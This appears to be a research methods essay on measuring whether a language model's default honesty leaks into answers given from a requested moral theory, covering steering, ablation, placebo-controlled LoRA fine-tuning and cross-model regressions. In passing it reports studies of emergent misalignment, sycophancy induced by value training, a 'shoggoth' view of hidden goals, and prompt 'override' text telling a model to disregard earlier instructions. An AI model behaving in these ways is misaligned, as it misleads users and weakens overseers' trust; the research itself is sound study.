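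Adding a vector shows that the answers can respond to a direction. Removing the direction shows whether the model was relying on it. If v has a length of 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

which sets the activations' component along v to zero. In the toy example, this reduces the default honesty weight from 6 to 0. The utilitarian weight stays at 0 in the model without leakage and falls from 3 to 0 in the model with leakage. The ratios are 0 and 0.5, which are the correct values, whereas steering gave 1 for both.

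This works only because the requested theory gives honesty no weight. A Kantian standpoint gives honesty weight of its own, so removing the direction would change the Kantian answers even without leakage. The questions also have to rule out any chance that somebody discovers the lie, as the widow case does. In a real model, setting the component to zero may not mean that honesty counts for nothing, so it is probably safer to set it to its average on texts unrelated to honesty. Removal could also stop the model from understanding the question, which is another reason to repeat the comprehension check.

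Removing a vector can also fail to reveal a real effect. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice as before on 98% to 99% of pairs, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing random directions changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same. The researchers' simplest explanation is that the choice depends on many directions, so removing this one changes little. When they retrained their formula after removing the original direction, it still predicted preferences well on similar tasks but no longer generalised to new topics.

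In a leakage test, removing the honesty direction could easily have little effect even on the default answers, which would suggest that the model probably represents honesty in other places too. The researcher could then remove several directions together, though this is more likely to damage the model. The most convincing evidence of leakage would come from questions where utilitarianism gives honesty no weight, if adding the direction moved the model's utilitarian answers towards honesty and removing it moved them away.

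### Whether a model has values apart from its persona

Researchers disagree about whether a model's default values belong to the model or only to the character it plays by default, usually called the Assistant.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model first learns to simulate many characters by predicting human text. Post-training, the stage that turns the model into a chatbot, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The default values belong to the Assistant roughly as a fictional character's values belong to the character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related hypothesis, in which the Assistant inherits its values from fragments of many speakers. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) concludes that if a model has a self at all, it is the Assistant.

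*The Assistant Axis* supports this picture. The study had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default Assistant minus the average over the roles. The Assistant sat close to one extreme of the main dimension on which the roles differed. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When prompted to be an economist, Qwen 3 32B replied without steering that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In models without post-training, steering towards the Assistant produced helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. This suggests that post-training built the Assistant largely from characters the models had already learned. However, the paper cautions that a single direction is unlikely to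 capture the whole persona, and that parts of it may be in the weights without appearing in the activations.

The axis is also useful for checking an honesty vector. The traits at the Assistant end include "transparent", so an honesty vector may overlap with the axis and move the model away from the requested standpoint. Han and colleagues' formula could remove the overlap, but if the default values are the Assistant's, it might also remove some of the honesty the researcher wants to shift. It seems better to leave the vector intact and measure the model's position on the axis under the utilitarian instruction, before and after steering. The researcher can then discard any steering strength that moves the model much closer to the Assistant.

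Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. One extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, that the model has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. The other is the "operating system" view that the model is a neutral simulator and only its characters have goals. An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple router that chooses which character to play, in service of a goal none of the characters has. Another humanlike character might also be playing the Assistant, and could distort it to suit its own agenda.

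There is little evidence for any of these views. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text as they would have before post-training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. This is evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, since the model shows no sign of pursuing goals in such cases.

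An experiment with coin flips is harder to explain. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message saying that a coin would decide between two tasks, one the model tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. In one example, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant a harmful program. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same preference appeared across 50 variants, whereas the model without post-training typically chose the two outcomes about equally often.

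The Assistant was not speaking in any of these messages, so this looks like leakage, with default preferences affecting what the model writes for other speakers. But post-training may also have taught the model to avoid text that leads towards harmful content, whoever is speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject when asked to continue dangerous instructions outside a chat, which fits that explanation.

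Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of the Assistant beneath other personas and found no clear ones. They trained their formula on one persona, such as the strategist, and applied it to another, such as the slacker. After they adjusted for the slacker's actual preferences, the predictions correlated much more strongly with the strategist's preferences than with the Assistant's (0.67 versus 0.29 on average across such pairs). The predictions also shifted no more towards the Assistant's preferences than towards those of several other personas.

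This is evidence against a single hidden agent with Assistant-like preferences, but it is little evidence for or against leakage. The slacker's "actual preferences" came from choices the model made while playing the slacker. If the default values had leaked into those choices, adjusting for the slacker's preferences would have removed the leakage as well.

A leakage test can go ahead without settling this dispute, because it defines default values by the model's answers, but the dispute does affect which prompt wording we should expect to leak more. If the operating system view is right, "You are an act utilitarian" replaces the Assistant with another character, while "Which answer follows from act utilitarianism?" leaves the Assistant speaking. The second wording should then give the Assistant's values more opportunity to leak, but Lee, Kwon and colleagues' results on first-person wording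 suggested the opposite.

On the shoggoth view, the model could have values that affect every answer, whichever character is speaking. A vector built from the Assistant's replies might change how the Assistant behaves without changing those values. The default answers would then shift while the utilitarian answers stayed the same, giving a leakage ratio near 0 even though the model's deeper values were influencing both sets of answers.

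## Shifting values with targeted fine-tuning

Steering has an inherent flaw for this test, because it can add honesty to the model's answers whether the model is speaking for itself or for an act utilitarian. Fine-tuning might avoid this problem if the training examples are ordinary questions that don't request a standpoint. Training on them might change the default values without changing the model's idea of what a utilitarian would say. It might also change both, since nothing in the examples limits the change to the default values. Gilg and colleagues' preference directions failed to transfer to a persona trained into a large Qwen model, which gives some reason to hope that training can change the default values alone. The procedure below is a proposal based on studies that trained values into models for other purposes.

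### Three copies of one model

The researcher makes three copies of a model that follows instructions. All three train on the same few thousand questions, such as whether to tell a colleague that his report was poor, in the same format and for the same number of steps, but with different answers. The honest copy trains on answers that recommend telling the truth, the dishonest copy on answers that recommend a kind lie, and the placebo copy on the original model's own answers. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) uses less memory than training the whole model, because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The copies then differ only in their adapters.

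Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained a placebo of this kind. They taught models to give one value low ratings on a questionnaire, and trained another copy on the same prompts with every rating unchanged. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much a placebo can matter. They give the share of replies that advise telling the widow the truth.

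| Copy | No standpoint | Act utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Original, untrained | 50% | 20% |
| Placebo | 50% | 30% |
| Honest | 70% | 34% |
| Dishonest | 30% | 26% |

Comparing the honest copy with the original gives a leakage ratio of 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7. But the placebo's utilitarian answers also rose by 10 points, perhaps because short training answers made every copy less likely to work through the consequences. Comparing the honest copy with the placebo instead gives 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. Comparing it with the dishonest copy gives 8 ÷ 40, also 0.2, and this estimate is steadier because its denominator is larger.

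Subtraction can't remove every effect of training. Suppose the original model has no leakage, but training makes all the copies fail to adopt the requested standpoint a third of the time. The honest and dishonest copies will differ by a third as much under the standpoint as they do by default, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The placebo doesn't correct this, so the researcher has to test separately how reliably each copy follows instructions, for instance with the invented board game suggested for steering.

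The placebo answers should come from the original model, because another model's answers may pass on its values even when the questions are only arithmetic. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of "teacher" models towards the survey answers of opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including school arithmetic. They then trained smaller "student" models on the answers. No test set asked for opinions, yet the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' in every combination of test set, student model and pair of groups. Placebo data written by the honest copy could therefore make the placebo model more honest.

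Each trained copy first completes the manipulation check, on questions that were not in its training data, and then the comprehension check. After both checks, it answers the test questions with and without the standpoint. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, so it would be sensible to train each copy at least three times. Collecting more replies from a single trained copy would not show how much the results vary between runs.

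### Three ways to train a value

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) shows the model a question with an answer and trains it to reproduce that answer.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. It measures this change from the model's starting probabilities.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) trains a model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are honest and score 1 while the other two score 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each honest answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each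 dishonest one −1.73. If all eight answers are honest, their scores are identical, so the model learns nothing from that question.

The methods respond differently to mixed data. Suppose a share *p* of the examples favour the truth and the rest favour the lie. SFT trains the model towards recommending the truth with probability *p*, wherever it started. For DPO, the ideal end point is

new log odds = starting log odds + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ β

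where β is a setting that limits how far the model moves. With *p* = 0.5 the last term is zero, so the conflicting examples cancel and the model stays where it was. With *p* = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a model that starts at even odds ends up recommending the truth 98% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this, but the formula shows why DPO is a poor tool for small, predictable shifts.

### Mixtures as graded doses

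Liu and colleagues tested the three methods on mixed data. They took American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed, for three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they built eleven training sets, with the share of answers from one group rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on these sets in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Training used half of the questions, reworded in 25 ways, and left out the other half.

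The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match one group, leaving out answers that match neither. On the trained questions, scores were usually further from an even split than the training mixture was, by about 12 percentage points on average for the party questions. On the untrained questions, scores moved in the same direction but less far, and most of the change came between mixtures of 30% and 70%. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their scores on the trained questions stayed close to the mixture.

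For a leakage test, such a series could vary honesty in steps. The useful mixtures would probably contain between 30% and 70% honest answers, since more extreme ones might entrench the trained answers without shifting the value much further. The researcher should plot the utilitarian answers against the measured default answers rather than against the mixture, because the mixture is a poor guide to how far the values moved. In this invented series, the slope of that plot is the leakage ratio.

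| Honest answers in training | Advise the truth, no standpoint | Advise the truth, act utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 15% |
| 40% | 40% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 22% |
| 70% | 75% | 25% |

For every 10-point rise in the default answers, the utilitarian answers rise by 2 points, a ratio of 0.2 throughout. If the utilitarian answers had stayed at 20% until the last dose and then jumped, a side effect of heavy training would be a more likely explanation than leakage. The 50% copy can't replace the placebo, because training on a balanced mixture would make a model less honest if it recommended the truth 80% of the time to begin with.

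The model's starting values also affect the result. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and retrained each on all eleven mixtures. A further round of SFT brought every version back to an even split with a mixture somewhere between 40% and 60%. Balanced data barely moved the versions trained with DPO, as the formula predicts, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore an even split with any mixture. SFT also ran at a learning rate 40 times higher than the other two methods, which may partly explain why it overwrote existing values more easily. Still, SFT looks like the best choice for a series of doses, especially if the original model already has strong views on honesty.

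Unlike the models in the proposed test, these were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Before SFT, they chose the first option listed for at least 94.9% of the questions, so they had no measurable opinions to shift. Instruction-tuned models also exaggerated lopsided data after SFT, but Liu and colleagues did not ask any model to answer from a moral theory.

### Training history and sensitivity to the prompt

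Two copies of a model with the same default answers can still respond very differently to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues showed this by adding text to the prompt that pushed a model towards the other party's answers. The "endorsement" text attributed the opposing answer to a source, and the "override" text told the model to disregard earlier instructions and choose that answer. The table shows how often the added text flipped an answer that had matched the model's preferred party, for versions of Llama 3.1 8B with two stages of training.

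| Leaning after first stage | Final leaning | Flipped by endorsement | Flipped by override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 21% | 58% |
| Republican | Neutral | 4% | 7% |
| Democratic | Neutral | 1% | 5% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 9% | 39% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 2% | 14% |
| Republican | Democratic | 1% | 2% |

Models that ended up neutral after a partisan first stage hardly flipped at all, even though they had no strong view to give up. The early one-sided training seems to have made them less responsive to text in the prompt, and later training did not undo this.

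A requested standpoint is also prompt text that should change the answer. If one-sided training makes the honest copy less responsive to prompts in general, it will show the same false leakage as a disobedient copy. The placebo copy may not have this problem, since its training data are not one-sided. Matching copies by their scores on an honesty questionnaire wouldn't help, because the override text flipped some of the Democratic-leaning versions in the table about twenty times as often as others.

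The comparison with a moral standpoint is imperfect. The override text specifies an answer, while a model told to "answer as an act utilitarian" has to work one out, and these models had been trained only to pick numbered options. Still, the precautions take little extra work. Every copy should start from the same original model and go through the same stages in the same order, so a researcher shouldn't make the dishonest copy by retraining the honest one. Each copy should also answer some questions with an override instruction on a neutral subject. If the honest copy flips much less often than the placebo, its leakage ratio is suspect.

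### Trained values and answer habits

A fine-tuned copy that recommends telling the truth on its training questions may have learned to value honesty, or only to write "tell him the truth" after questions of a certain form. The evidence on which of these happens is mixed, and the result depends a good deal on how the training data is worded.

Nie and colleagues wrote 594 descriptions of people's priorities, covering Schwartz's ten values, and turned them into 16,000 rating questions. For each value, they trained an adapter to give that value the lowest rating, 1 out of 6, and to rate the other nine as before. On descriptions that the models had not seen, the target ratings fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points across the three models, while the other ratings changed by 0.18 to 0.56 points on average. The adapters would easily pass a manipulation check based on a questionnaire.

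They then had the models judge stories of personal conflict from Reddit. GPT-4o had labeled each story with the value at stake and the verdict expected from someone who cared less about it. Two people checked a sample and found the labels generally reasonable. A model's score rises by 2 points for every percentage point of probability that moves from the high-value verdict to the low-value one. Compared with the placebo copies, scores rose by 5.1 points for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B. So the training affected moral judgments in a completely different format, although even the largest gain amounts to a shift of only about 9 percentage points.

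Conformity was the exception. Its questionnaire ratings fell, but the verdicts moved slightly the wrong way in all three models. Nie and colleagues noticed that 74.5% of the conformity descriptions contained words of restraint such as "follow", "obey" or "respect". When they rewrote these descriptions in terms of positive action, the scores in all three models rose from between −3.6 and −2.4 to between 2.0 and 3.6. Rewriting descriptions of other values in the language of restraint lowered their scores. For example, the score for universalism in Qwen3 8B fell from 14.6 to −11.8.

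This matters for honesty because one part of it, volunteering painful truths, is something a person does, while the other, an aversion to falsehoods, is naturally described as not lying. Training data about not lying could therefore change the copy's ratings but not its advice, and the copy would pass a questionnaire even though its values hadn't shifted in the way the test needs. This is another reason to keep dilemmas in the manipulation check.

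It may also be harder to make a model more honest than less honest. When Nie and colleagues trained values up instead of down, the average effect on the verdicts was smaller (0.6 to 3.6 points, compared with 5.0 to 18.3). The models already rated most values highly, which left little room to raise them. If the same is true of honesty, most of the usable range will come from the dishonest copy.

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested generalisation more strictly and made much narrower changes. Ripa and Davies changed individual moral judgments in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, so that "cheating on an exam", for example, illustrated "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". After fine-tuning with LoRA, the model produced the new word every time on the edited sentence, 86% of the time when the action was reworded, and 93% of the time when only the linking verb was reworded. ROME, which rewrites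 one layer's weights to change a single association, also scored almost 100% on the edited sentence but only 27% when the action was reworded, so the new judgment was mostly tied to the original wording.

The model is old and the task is only to complete a sentence, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Ripa and Davies also say that their test for unwanted effects on other judgments was limited. A leakage test could still use their method of checking by thoroughly rewording some of the training dilemmas and comparing the results with those on the original wording and on entirely new dilemmas. If honesty rises only on the original wording, the copy has learned a habit tied to that wording.

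Some generalisation is fairly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured how often they did so on others. They converted each rate to a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. On this scale, the results for a given pair of topics fell close to a straight line:

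z(untrained topic) = a + b × z(trained topic)

If *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time will give unsafe advice on the other topic 31% of the time. If its rate on medicine is 84%, its rate on the other topic will be 50%. Nearly the same line fit the results across models and training settings, with an R² of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main analysis. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate for unsafe advice (median R² of 0.67) than for sycophancy (0.94).

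The same scale could be useful for the graded doses, with default answers in place of the trained topic and utilitarian answers in place of the untrained one. The slope would then measure leakage with less distortion when some copies recommend the truth nearly always or almost never. This is only an analogy, and the line may not turn out to be straight when plotted.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found a way to limit the spread. When they trained only three layers, unsafe advice generally spread less if those layers came late in the network. From medicine to do-it-yourself, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made hardly any difference, and the behaviour was about as common on new topics as on the trained one. A shift in default values is supposed to reach new topics, so training only the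 late layers to reduce the side effects of an honesty shift could give the copy a habit without changing its values. Training all the layers seems the better starting point, with training only the late layers as a variation.

### Steering compared with LoRA-DPO

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) compared steering and fine-tuning as ways to give advice that fits the user's values. The study used 152 value profiles from an American survey and scenarios in which two values conflict. Llama 3.1 8B was steered or trained towards the two relevant values that mattered most to each user. For fine-tuning, they trained one LoRA adapter per value with DPO. Another model rated which values each reply expressed. The table shows the correlation between those ratings and the user's own ranking, and a judge's score for the logic of the reply.

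| Method | Match with user's values | Logic (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Naming the values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Steering and prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| LoRA-DPO and prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

LoRA-DPO shifted the values slightly more than steering did and harmed the logic less. Some of the apparent harm may come from the judge. Human raters gave the combination of LoRA-DPO and prompt 3.88 for logic, though they did not rate any steered replies. Both methods worked least well for users who prioritized power, status or achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious and prosocial defaults, which would make some value shifts much harder to produce than others.

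Nie and colleagues got a very different result from the same two methods. On the Reddit stories, DPO and steering both had average effects close to zero or in the wrong direction, and only SFT worked. Their DPO and steering data were short statements for and against a value, while Poole and Jahanbakhsh used advice and then tested the models on advice. The format of the data may matter more than the choice of method. That is a reason to build the widow case's training set from advice.

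In the last row of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's table, the adapter changed the answers even when the prompt already specified which values to follow. This doesn't establish leakage, because the adapter and the prompt favoured the same values. A leakage test requires them to conflict, for example by combining an adapter trained for honesty with a prompt that gives honesty no weight.

### Misalignment and sycophancy as side effects

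The dishonest copy is at particular risk of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on insecure code had this effect. Their own models gave dangerous advice on household repairs after training on dangerous medical advice.

A copy trained to recommend lies might likewise become generally malicious. It would then advise the friend to lie for reasons unrelated to how much it values honesty, and when answering as a utilitarian it might recommend things that make everybody worse off. Using only kind lies in the training data should reduce this risk but may not remove it. The value-irrelevant questions should help reveal a malicious copy. Calculating separate leakage ratios for the honest and dishonest copies, each against the placebo, would also help, because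 averaging ratios of 0.1 and 0.8, for example, would hide the problem.

Sycophancy is a subtler side effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B on 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and courtesy. For each value, it trained one copy with a grader whose instructions emphasised the value and another with a grader whose instructions favoured the opposite. It then measured how often the copies agreed with users who needed correcting. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed 39.9% of the time, a neutral copy 37.9%, and the copies trained away from the values 36.9%. The gap of 2.95 percentage points between the two trained groups is small, but it had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10, and for all 20 values the copy trained towards the value agreed more often than the copy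 trained away from it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose those values because they seemed likely to reward flattery, so the gap is not typical of value training. In a control experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions, which makes it unlikely that merely emphasising a value increases sycophancy. The grading instructions offer a simpler explanation. For supportiveness, for example, the grader had to penalise replies that challenged the user's position.

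Training a model towards honesty resembles the opposite half of this experiment. Several of the instructions used to suppress a value asked for honest criticism or blunt correction, so honesty training could reduce sycophancy in the same way. A less sycophantic copy might be less willing to give a user the utilitarian answer he asked for, or might add its own disapproval, and either could be mistaken for leakage. The researcher should therefore measure sycophancy in every copy and write training examples in which honest answers sometimes agree with the user. It also makes sense to stop training once the copies pass the manipulation check, since the effect grew with training.

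Damage to general ability seems a smaller worry. Liu and colleagues found no systematic relationship between the mixture of opinions and performance on eight standard tests, although training itself could raise or lower the scores. A placebo copy can control for that effect.

### Training away the leakage

If fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to answer from a requested standpoint, trying to restore it by adding examples of good answers to the training set would undermine the test. These examples might be a few hundred dilemmas answered correctly as an act utilitarian, a Kantian and so on. A correct utilitarian answer leaves out the model's own preference for honesty, so such examples would train the fine-tuned copies not to leak their own values.

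As in the steering example, the original model gives honesty a weight of 6 by default and a weight of 3 as an act utilitarian, because half of its default leaks. Training produces an honest copy with a default weight of 8 and a dishonest copy with a default weight of 4.

| Training data | Utilitarian weight, honest copy | Utilitarian weight, dishonest copy | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty examples only | 4 | 2 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
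| Honesty and standpoint examples | 0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 |

The second result is correct for the trained copies but not for the model that people use. The usual checks would not catch this error, because the copies would show the intended change in default values and an excellent grasp of utilitarianism. A developer who wanted to reduce leakage might deliberately train on such examples, but they should not be part of a test meant to measure it.

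The opposite mistake is to teach the copies to leak. Training will do this if some of the honesty examples include a persona or a moral theory in the prompt and the answer recommends the truth regardless. A researcher could include such examples by accident when drawing the questions from real conversations, because many of those begin with instructions about a role.

The safest course is to leave standpoints out of the training data and accept some loss of skill, provided that the copies still pass the comprehension check. If they don't, the researcher can add practice in following instructions unrelated to values, such as writing in a set format or applying the rules of a game. Even this might teach the copies to give the prompt priority in general, so it is worth training one set with the practice examples and one without, and reporting both ratios.

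## Comparing models that have different default values

Outside researchers can rarely steer or fine-tune a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, but closed models already differ in their default values. If two models are asked to answer as an act utilitarian and their answers differ in the same direction as their default answers, leakage is one possible explanation.

### A regression across models

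The researcher asks every model the same questions, with and without the requested standpoint, and collects perhaps 100 replies each time. The next step is to fit this equation:

S(m, q) = a(q) + b × D(m, q) + e(m, q)

D(m, q) is the share of model m's default replies to question q that recommend the truth, and S(m, q) is the same share when the model answers as an act utilitarian. The term a(q) is a *fixed effect*, a separate constant for each question, and e(m, q) is the remaining error.

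The slope b is the equivalent of the leakage ratio for comparisons between models. If one model's default answer to a question is 10 points more in favour of the truth than another's, its utilitarian answer is on average 10 × b points more in favour of it.

In this invented example, the widow's case appears beside one in which a landlord asks whether to tell a new tenant that the boiler leaks gas. A utilitarian would favour lying in the widow's case and telling the truth in the landlord's.

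| Model | Widow, default | Widow, utilitarian | Boiler, default | Boiler, utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 70% | 86% |
| B | 40% | 14% | 80% | 90% |
| C | 60% | 18% | 90% | 94% |

On the widow question, the defaults differ from their average by −20, 0 and 20 points, and the utilitarian answers differ from theirs by −4, 0 and 4. On the boiler question, the defaults differ by −10, 0 and 10, and the utilitarian answers again by −4, 0 and 4. To get the slope b, the researcher multiplies each default difference by the matching utilitarian difference, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared default differences. This gives (160 + 80) ÷ (800 + 200), or 0.24. The slope is 0.2 for the widow question alone and 0.4 for the boiler question alone. The combined slope is closer to the widow question's because the defaults vary more there.

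Without the fixed effects, the slope would be 1.41. The models' defaults and utilitarianism both favour the truth more strongly in the boiler case, and an ordinary regression would count this agreement as leakage.

Random error in the default answers flattens the slope. With 100 replies, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If the models' true defaults on a question have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimated slope will be about 10² ÷ (10² + 5²), or 80%, of the true one. Collecting more replies reduces this error.

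Errors that affect both sets of answers can instead create a slope where there is no leakage. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that switching a question from one side's terminology to the other's shifted ten models' political stances by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Building one side's premise into the question made a difference of 1.14 points. If a question about honesty uses the word "deceive", the models most easily swayed by loaded words may recommend telling the truth more often, both by default and when answering as utilitarians. Neutral wording helps, and so does using different paraphrases for the two sets of answers. Deference to the presumed questioner, which Törnberg and Schimmel studied, could have a similar effect.

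### Differences in ability and obedience

The regression is observational, because nobody changes a model's values and measures the effect. The models also differ in capability, in how they interpret the theory and in how closely they follow instructions, and any of these differences may be related to their default values.

Suppose that smaller models misread utilitarianism as disapproving of lies, and that they also happen to be more honest by default. A small model might recommend telling the truth in 60% of its default answers and 25% of its utilitarian ones, while a large model does so in 20% and 5%. The slope between the two models is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, even if changing either model's honesty would not change its utilitarian answers.

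A researcher can add comprehension and obedience scores to the regression, but a dozen models are too few to estimate several effects at once. The regression can instead include a separate constant for each model, which removes anything that raises all of a model's utilitarian answers by the same amount. The constant also removes the model's general level of honesty, so the slope depends only on how the model's defaults vary from question to question.

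Obedience is especially hard to control for. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models from six developers the same requests with and without an added instruction. For 100 mildly questionable requests, the instruction was to keep values out of the reasoning, which is close to what a user wants when asking for somebody else's standpoint. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or complied under protest on 25 of them, GPT-5 on 21, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one. The DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models never did either. The models' default behavior poorly predicted this resistance. Without the instruction, Llama rejected the framing of 77 of the 100 requests and Qwen rejected that of 25, yet neither resisted once the instruction was added.

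All six models followed at least 18 of 20 instructions about style. Two models could therefore seem equally obedient on a neutral test, such as the invented board game, but respond very differently to instructions that touch on values. A model's resistance to those instructions may itself be leakage, if its values cause it, or it could come from a separate rule in the model's training. When the added instruction asked for reasoning, GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld the reasoning on 99 of 100 items, and no other model ever did this. The six models judged one another's replies, and Jalal-Kamali derived the categories from some of those replies, but the results held up on items not used to create the categories.

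### From unrelated models to copies of one model

Comparisons become more convincing as the models have more in common. The table runs from the weakest design to the strongest.

| Models compared | What they share | Main differences besides values |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | Little beyond the test itself | Developer, data, size, ability, obedience |
| Different sizes from one family | Developer and much of the training | Ability |
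| Successive versions of one model | Developer and often a similar size | Every other change in the new training |
| Copies of one base model | Everything before the copies diverged | Side effects of the extra training |

Comparing model sizes within a family can still give badly misleading results. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to four Gemma 3 and four Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 prompt variations for each persona. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian by default. The table shows the share of economic questions on which each Gemma model's most likely answer was left-wing. A model that ignored the content of the questions would score 50%.

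| Gemma 3 model | Default | Libertarian-left persona | Authoritarian-right persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 billion | 56% | 57% | 50% |
| 12 billion | 61% | 78% | 26% |
| 27 billion | 71% | 84% | 23% |

Regressing the persona answers on the defaults in this table gives a slope of about 1.7 for the libertarian-left persona and −1.5 for the authoritarian-right one. Model size can explain both slopes, since larger models have a more definite default and also play both personas better. This explanation is simpler than left-wing values leaking heavily into one persona and in reverse into the other. Leakage may still be present, but the effect of size hides it. A researcher should therefore exclude models that can't do the task and run the regression under opposed standpoints to see whether the slope changes sign.

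Successive versions of a model are often closer in ability, but their defaults can still differ a good deal. Costa and colleagues reported that the average purity rating on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire fell from 2.55 for DeepSeek V3 to 1.35 for V3.1, on a scale from 0 to 5, while the fairness rating hardly changed. A researcher could test whether the newer version also gives purity less weight when it answers from a standpoint that leaves open how much purity matters. However, the same update may also have changed how the model follows instructions.

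Copies of one base model are the best option because they differ only in their extra training. If the researcher trains the copies, the comparison is the fine-tuning experiment described in the previous section.

Comparing a model with itself in two languages keeps the weights the same, but the language can also change what the persona means. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five political identities from Argentina in English, Spanish and French. Qwen-2.5's default answers showed no clear shift between languages, but its answers under four of the five identities did. "Peronista" probably has different associations in Spanish and in English, and the same could be true of "utilitarian".

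### Twelve models from four developers

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, provide some of the most detailed measurements of how models' default values differ. They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that brought the two values into conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale for each request, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used these scales to score every answer. On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly.

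The models' values often differed by developer. Compared with the other models, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Zhang and colleagues selected requests on which the models disagreed, so the models differ less in ordinary use than these counts suggest. Claude 4 Opus identified the values in every answer, including those from Claude models.

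Of the twelve models, five were from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. A regression on them would have fewer than twelve independent cases, because models from one developer share data, training methods and often a written specification of how to behave. If Anthropic's five models are both more honest by default and more reluctant to recommend a lie when answering as utilitarians, a single training decision unrelated to leakage could have caused both tendencies in all five.

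A standard approximation gives the effective number of cases as

n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where n is the number of models, k the number per family and r the correlation between models in the same family. With twelve models in four equal families and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 12 ÷ 2.6, or about 4.6. Four families can't prove much. Even if ranking them by default honesty and by utilitarian honesty gave the same order, this would happen by chance once in 24 times. Asking more questions makes each model's answers more precise but does not add any families.

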